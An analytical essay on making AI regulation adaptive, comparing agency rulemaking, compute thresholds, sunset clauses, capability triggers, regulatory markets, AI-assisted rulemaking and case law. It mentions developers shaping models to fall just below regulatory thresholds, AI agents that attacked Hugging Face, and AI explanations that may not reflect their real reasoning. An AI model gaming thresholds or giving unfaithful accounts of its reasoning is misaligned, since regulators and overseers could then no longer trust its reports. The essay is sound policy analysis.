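Workplace safety regulation shows that handing work to an agency doesn't guarantee speed. In 1970 Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to set safety standards, so that Congress would not have to pass a law about each chemical. The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) calls this problem ossification. Agencies face so many procedures and so much legal risk that they avoid making rules and rely on informal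 guidance, which the public has less chance to influence. An AI statute could reduce the delay by specifying which details the agency may change quickly, such as the contents of an incident report.

Thresholds are easier to change because the agency only has to replace a number. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the export of chips to China if they exceeded certain technical limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions whose connections to other chips were slow enough to fall just below one of the limits. The department rewrote the limits a year later, after customers had bought many of the modified chips. AI developers could similarly design models to fall just below a compute threshold.

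The European Commission may change the EU's compute threshold on its own, but the European Parliament or the member states can block the change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. This keeps some democratic control and slows changes only modestly. Officials could only raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, so they could not extend the rules to smaller models that proved dangerous.

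The EU used a code of practice to explain what the Act's general duties mean for developers of general-purpose models. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants, including the companies concerned. They finished in July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Hadfield objects that such arrangements leave private bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, with little input from governments.

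A sunset clause is supposed to make legislators reconsider a rule after they have seen it work. Chemists had been evading drug laws by slightly altering the fentanyl molecule, so in February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration banned the whole class of fentanyl's close chemical relatives for two years. The ban covered substances that nobody had tested, some of which might have been harmless or medically useful. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in July 2025. Repeated extensions create uncertainty without prompting much reconsideration. A sunset clause in an AI rule would work better if an independent evaluator had to report on the rule's effects before legislators voted to renew it.

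Mandatory reviews depend on somebody enforcing the deadline. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 percent after a court had ordered it to complete a review.

For AI, even a prompt yearly review may be too slow. The first International AI Safety Report, which advises governments, came out in January 2025. By October its editors had decided to publish an early update, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They note that recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs, so a review that only adjusted a compute threshold would have missed those gains. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's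 definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass any changes.

### Rules that tighten when a capability appears

A capability trigger avoids most of this delay because people agree on the stricter rule beforehand. Anthropic's safety policy had included one since 2023. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for giving serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards immediately. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself. It could also rewrite the policy, as it did in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

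A legislature could put a trigger into law and have an outside evaluator judge whether it has been met. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots and other AI with a physical body, proposes pilot schemes to test triggers that officials can revise. It also proposes measuring delays in government, including how long information takes to reach officials and how long they take to respond. In the Medicare breach, information took 84 days to reach officials. A government that tracked these delays could see whether its reforms were shortening them.

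A rule triggered by a model's capabilities can fail if the test cannot measure them. Suppose a law had imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Before November, METR's tasks could not have reliably shown that a model had passed that threshold, so the duties might never have taken effect. The law should therefore treat a model as over the threshold when it exceeds the range of the test. Developers would also have to hand over the relevant data. OpenAI says laboratories should have to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating AI research, which would be a useful start. But the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic show that evaluators also need a right to give the regulator the full evidence.

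### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have a more ambitious proposal, which they set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They would have private companies compete to invent methods of regulation, under government supervision:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants. For example, a model must not make it easier for someone to build a biological weapon than it would be with tools other than AI.
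2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Each AI developer must choose a licensed regulator, pay it and follow its technical rules.
4. The government checks the private regulators' results and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fail.

Elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable, while specialists could revise the technical rules without waiting for a legislature. The private regulators could raise money from investors or donors and pay salaries that a government agency could not. If one regulator invented a cheaper, more reliable test for deception, developers would have a reason to switch to that regulator.

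The closest existing model is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. But FINRA has no competitors, and some critics think it now behaves much like a government agency. The licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act would compete for customers, though they would have less freedom than FINRA to write the rules.

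Competition could also reward leniency, since developers may prefer whichever regulator gives them the least trouble. The proposal's answer is that a regulator that lets standards slip will lose its licence and with it all its customers. Suppose that leniency would bring a private regulator an extra $40 million a year, and that losing its licence would cost it $200 million. Leniency pays, on average, unless the yearly chance of losing the licence exceeds

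$40 million ÷ $200 million = 20%

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) accepts that governments would need enough expertise to judge the results and make this threat realistic. Judging results is feasible for car crashes or false statements by chatbots, which happen often enough to measure, but much harder for catastrophes. If a regulator oversees ten models and each has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of a year without one is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. A government that judged the regulator by its record would probably conclude that it was doing well. Governments would have to test regulators in other ways, such as giving them a model with a hidden fault and seeing whether they found it.

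*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of how companies and private regulators adapt to one another. It recommends that the government reward regulators by default and withhold the reward when they miss something they should have found. It warns that if regulators were rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies would adjust to how hard the regulators were looking, and the regulators would have less reason to improve their methods.

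The small number of frontier developers is another obstacle. With about five laboratories and three private regulators, each regulator would have only one or two major customers and could hardly afford to lose one. The government might also hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence if the other two couldn't take on its work. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* itself lists collusion among regulators, and between regulators and AI companies, as risks. A regulatory market seems more promising for the thousands of businesses that use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, which would provide enough customers for real competition and enough cases to measure results.

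### Letting AI help write the rules

A regulator could also try to keep up by using AI. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws five lessons from administrative law, the rules that control government agencies. Legislatures already delegate decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims, and Caputo thinks people would face the same two problems when delegating to AI.

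| Lesson | How it works for agencies | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Balance ability against control | Agencies have room to use their expertise, but courts no longer defer to their reading of their own statutes | People choose how much freedom to give the AI and keep the means to oversee it |
| Limit what is delegated | Congress must supply a guiding principle and be explicit about major questions | People design critical risk thresholds themselves, or closely direct the AI that does |
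| Require a proper process | Agencies must give their real reasons and consider all the evidence | The AI explains its decisions, and people inspect its reasoning |
| Involve the public | Agencies invite comments on proposed rules | The AI has to consider and answer comments from people |
| Accept help from experts | Congress relies on agencies for specialised work | People let AI do some of the work of governing AI |

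Caputo applies this to the thresholds at which a company must run a full safety evaluation. An AI system could research and propose a threshold under clear instructions, and an accountable human could then accept or reject it. He would also consider letting AI decide where to direct a company's limited safety testing, with human approval for large changes. He calls the analysis preliminary.

The comparison with agencies is weakest on the third lesson. A court can order officials to hand over emails and question them under oath about why they made a decision, but an AI system's written explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. Caputo hopes better tools for examining models will eventually make models' reasons clearer than those of officials. METR's failed experiment with AI-designed evaluations also suggests that models are not yet good at the judgement this work requires.

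A regulator would face a further conflict of interest, because the most capable models come from the companies it regulates. If it used OpenAI's model to propose a threshold for OpenAI, it would need to compare the result with those from other developers' models and have its own staff check the reasoning. Using AI to summarise thousands of public comments is less risky, since officials can check a sample against the originals. It could also considerably speed up the procedures that slow agencies down.

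### Leaving adaptation to the courts

Dickinson argues that legislators should do less, because general laws on negligence, contract and fraud already apply to new technology, and "the law must not chase it". For example, a website that hurries customers with a fake countdown is deceiving them in a way that consumer law already prohibits. Judges can apply an old principle to new facts without predicting where the technology will go.

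He thinks specific statutes have the opposite problem. Legislators write them in a panic, with too little knowledge, and large companies help shape them. The statutes are then hard to repeal when the technology changes. The EU's experience partly supports this, since the 2021 proposal needed major changes before it became law. General law can also be reasonably quick. The Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot applied ordinary negligence principles and ruled about 15 months after the customer booked his flights.

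Larger changes in case law have often taken much longer. In MacPherson v. Buick, in 1916, New York's highest court let an injured driver sue a carmaker that had not sold him the car directly, but American courts began to adopt general strict liability for defective products only in the 1960s. Judges can decide only the cases that come before them, usually after somebody has suffered harm and can identify who caused it. Hugging Face could not have sued OpenAI before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and no principle of negligence would have required OpenAI to give a regulator quarterly figures on its monitoring.

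Some of Dickinson's evidence also supports a role for legislation. The consumer law in his countdown example includes the Federal Trade Commission Act, in which Congress banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and left an agency to apply the ban. The Act has lasted because its language is general, but it is still legislation enforced by a regulator.

His criticism is most persuasive against detailed rules on how to build or train a safe model, since today's best methods may soon be obsolete. It is weaker against a duty to report what a model can do and what has gone wrong, because legislators can impose that duty without knowing what the reports will contain.
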